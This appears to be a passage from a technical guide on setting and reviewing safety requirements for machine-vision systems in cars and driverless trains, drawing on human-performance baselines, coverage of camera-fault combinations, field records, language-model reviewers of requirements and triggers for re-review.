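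To compare frost with blur, Hu and colleagues used a scale of visual change from 0, meaning no loss of quality, to 1, meaning that no visual information remains. They found the level at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the original images, which was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes. These levels set the range of the requirements, so frost of up to 0.84, for example, must not make the model less accurate. A second type of requirement is that the model must give the same answer before and after the change, which testers can check without knowing the right answer.

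None of the 13 models the researchers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a model could fail this test without clearly losing accuracy. When they added noise to the images, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. That estimate is too uncertain to show clearly whether the noise reduced the model's accuracy.

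A requirement of this kind also needs an absolute threshold. Hu and colleagues give a small example in which ResNet50 is right about one image in three both before and after a change in brightness, and passes because its accuracy is unchanged. The limits also depend on the photographs. In a second collection with much lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a team would need to repeat the experiment with images like those from its own camera.

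Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, ran a larger study with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of damage and 16 object categories. No model they tested fully matched people across the range of damage. The gap between models and people was wider than earlier benchmarks had indicated, partly because those benchmarks used only five fixed settings for each kind of damage. People coped about equally well with different types of noise, so a team could save money by testing people on just one type. It would still have to test the model on all of them, because the models' results differed across types.

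European railway rules allow engineers to justify a new system by comparing it with a similar one that has an acceptable safety record. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver can serve as the reference for this comparison. They published 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators, at speeds from 40 to 160 km/h. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or near the track.

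These measurements could support a requirement on reaction time but not a limit on missed obstacles, because the published data don't include how many cubes the drivers failed to notice. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, so they were probably more alert than on an ordinary shift.

Human performance can vary too much to serve as a single target. Tagiew and Balaji cite German field experiments in which drivers typically noticed a person on the track at 240 metres by day but at less than 60 metres at night. Human performance may also be too low a target. In accident data from one European region, drivers could avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility. A machine that only matched them would hit the obstacle in about seven of ten such cases, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

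### Covering combinations of conditions

A panel may think of rain and dirty lenses separately but miss the combination. Situation coverage is a way to list such combinations systematically. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply it to robustness requirements for a car's camera in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*.

The team starts from an existing list of 30 factors that can degrade a camera, in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, the environment and interactions with the rest of the car. Experts decide which factors matter, divide each into states and note which ones occur together. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The team then combines the states within each group, and each row of the resulting table becomes a partial operational domain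 in which the performance requirements must hold.

The five tables have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. That is manageable because the method doesn't combine factors from different groups. A scratched lens is in the use group and low light is in the environment group, so no row contains both. Combining all five tables would produce more than 80 million rows. Experts could instead name the few combinations across groups that worry them most.

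Experts should also check the links between factors. The list of factors marks lens scratches as occurring together with obstructions, yet one row of the table for use contains a scratch without an obstruction. Scratches can occur alone, so the row belongs in the table, but the team should explain what the link means before using it to delete other rows.

Another gap is that Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these don't alter the image. A dropped frame gives the detector nothing to examine, and several in a row could have the same effect as consecutive misses, so the team needs to cover these factors in another requirement. The method is still a proposal with illustrative expert input, so nobody yet knows how many missing requirements it would find in practice.

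### Incidents and records from use

Records of a system in use can reveal conditions that neither the panel nor the people who built the simulator thought of. Hu and colleagues mention several crashes in which Tesla cars misclassified emergency vehicles. Those crashes give another company with a similar system reason to check whether its requirements cover emergency vehicles separately, or only vehicles on average.

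Serious incidents are rare, and Tagiew and Balaji note that railway operators are reluctant to publish their records. Teams can learn more quickly from ordinary driving. If the requirements assume that cars approach a crossing at no more than 50 km/h, a team can test that assumption with a week of speed logs, without anyone being hurt. Logs of sudden braking and of drivers taking over are also useful if someone checks them against the requirements.

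### Language models as reviewers

Language models can compare far more documents than a panel can read. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (2026), Di Miscio and Saracino of the chipmaker Nvidia estimate that a product's thousands of documents form tens of millions of pairs, and that comparing them by hand would take tens of thousands of working days. Their tool checks software requirements for correctness, completeness, consistency and how well engineers have broken them down, and it can flag problems but can't edit the requirements.

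Di Miscio and Saracino adjust the tool to miss as few defects as possible, even if this means more false alarms, but they don't publish a rate for either. They classify it as an assistance tool whose output must not be the only evidence that requirements are adequate. They expect it to need little formal qualification, partly because people and later checks should catch its mistakes. People will catch them only if they keep reading carefully, and the same slides list complacency among the risks.

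Figures published elsewhere are hard to interpret. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 171 defeaters that a language model had generated against two safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for equipment that protects CERN's particle accelerator. Two safety experts had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where, and why. One useful defeater was that the accelerator case relied entirely on a single system to detect beam loss.

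The experts often disagreed. They gave the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters the same score in 56% of cases, compared with about 57% expected by chance. Across all the comparisons, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from -0.02 to 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores, using defeaters on which the experts had agreed. Its average F1 score was 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall, so 0.84 could mean both are 84%, or precision is 95% and recall is 75%. F1 here measures agreement with the experts' scores, not whether a defeater identifies a real flaw. The defeaters come from a 2024 study, so they are weak evidence of what current models can find.

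Other work gives no better basis for estimating a detection rate. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), earlier researchers had used language models to write assurance cases and find defeaters, but not to review whole cases automatically. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes existing tools for finding defeaters as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement.

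A team can measure how well its own tool finds errors by planting some in the requirements. Suppose the moderator plants ten errors and the model raises 60 flags. Eight are planted errors, seven are real errors that nobody knew about, and 45 are false alarms. The model has found 80% of the planted errors, and 75% of its flags are false. At five minutes a flag, checking them all takes five hours, which is worthwhile for seven real errors. However, if the human panel found the same eight planted errors, the test does not show that the model can find errors the panel misses.

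For now, a language model should be used as an aid, not as an independent reviewer. It may overlook the same problems as the people who wrote the requirements if they used the same model to draft them, and it has no experience of the road that anyone could ask about later. Its findings can be as valuable as anyone's, because people can check them, but its approval should not count as another reviewer's approval. The capture-recapture estimate should also exclude its findings, since including them would treat the model as another reviewer with similar abilities. Human reviewers should submit their notes before they see the model's findings, so that they don't just check those.

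Someone also has to decide which flags to reject. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for dismissing each defeater. With 45 flags dismissed as false alarms, a short reason for each is enough for an assessor to notice if one was real.

### When the evidence disagrees

If the panel has approved a 7% miss rate for the crossing detector but the car hits pedestrians in simulation, the team should investigate the collisions rather than average the two results or hold a vote.

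After confirming that the car is safe with perfect perception, the team should ask whether the scenario belongs in the ODD. Bennaceur and colleagues ignore failures that occur only outside the intended conditions. They regard 50% fog as plausible but treat extreme fog as a reason to define the ODD more clearly. The team should write such rules before running the simulation, because afterwards it can be easy to dismiss an inconvenient scenario as unrealistic. Repeating a few of the failed runs on a test track with a dummy pedestrian would then show whether the simulator caused the failures.

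If the failure is real, the team can change the system, the requirement or the ODD. The experts may have judged isolated misses correctly, while the simulated collisions came from clustered ones. In that case the team can keep the 7% limit and add a limit on consecutive misses.

Changes need checking too. When Bennaceur and colleagues adjusted their detector to miss fewer children, the car braked unnecessarily more often. They also tried a larger detector, which was more accurate but took 1.6 milliseconds longer per image. They blamed this delay for late braking, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in that time, so a reviewer should look for another cause.

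The opposite conflict occurs when the simulation goes well but an expert objects. If a test driver says that children run out from behind parked vans, and no simulated child does, the good result is irrelevant to the objection. The finding should stay open until the team adds that scenario to the simulation.

Field records can seem to contradict a simulation when the fleet has driven too little to test it. If the simulation predicts one collision every 50,000 km, that rate gives the fleet a 67% chance of driving 20,000 km without one, so a collision-free record over that distance is weak evidence against the simulation. Over 200,000 km, the chance is only about 2%, and the team should suspect that the simulation overestimates the collision rate for the conditions in which the fleet drove.

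### Events that reopen the review

A verdict applies to the system and setting that the panel examined. The team should therefore agree in advance which events will reopen the review, and assign someone to watch for each one.

| Event | Example | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD changes | The car may now drive at 80 km/h | Conditions, thresholds and anything that depends on speed |
| A sensor or its position changes | A new windscreen distorts the image | Robustness requirements and the list of camera faults |
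| Retraining changes the pattern of failures | The average miss rate falls from 5% to 4%, but for children it rises from 6% to 15% | Failure modes and limits for each group |
| An unexpected incident or near miss occurs | The car brakes late for someone pushing a bicycle | The requirement involved and others with the same weakness |
| An assumption proves false | Speed logs show that 4% of approaches exceed 50 km/h | Every requirement that relies on the assumption |

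Retraining is the easiest of these to overlook, because average performance may improve even while the miss rate for some groups rises. A team that retrains every week can't convene a panel each time, but it could automatically check the miss rates for a fixed list of groups and reopen the review if any rate doubles.

In their lane-centring example, Shahbeigi and colleagues say that even one reproducible failure invalidates the earlier assumptions, and that the team must then repeat the safety process. The team should also set a date for another review even if nothing on the list happens, because small changes can add up without any one of them seeming important. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), industry interviewees described specifications for perception systems as particularly prone to change.

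Uber's test programme in Tempe shows why the list of triggers should include more than accidents. Before the fatal crash, test operators had encountered people crossing away from the crosswalks. If their reports had been a trigger, the company could have reopened the review to address the missing requirement before the crash.

A new review could also have examined how well the system kept track of people. When Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a similar fault, the car failed to brake for a crossing pedestrian as the chance of losing track of the pedestrian in each frame approached 50%. A team with a similar system could use the same test to set a limit on how often the system may lose track of people, and ask its operators which other kinds of movement to simulate.
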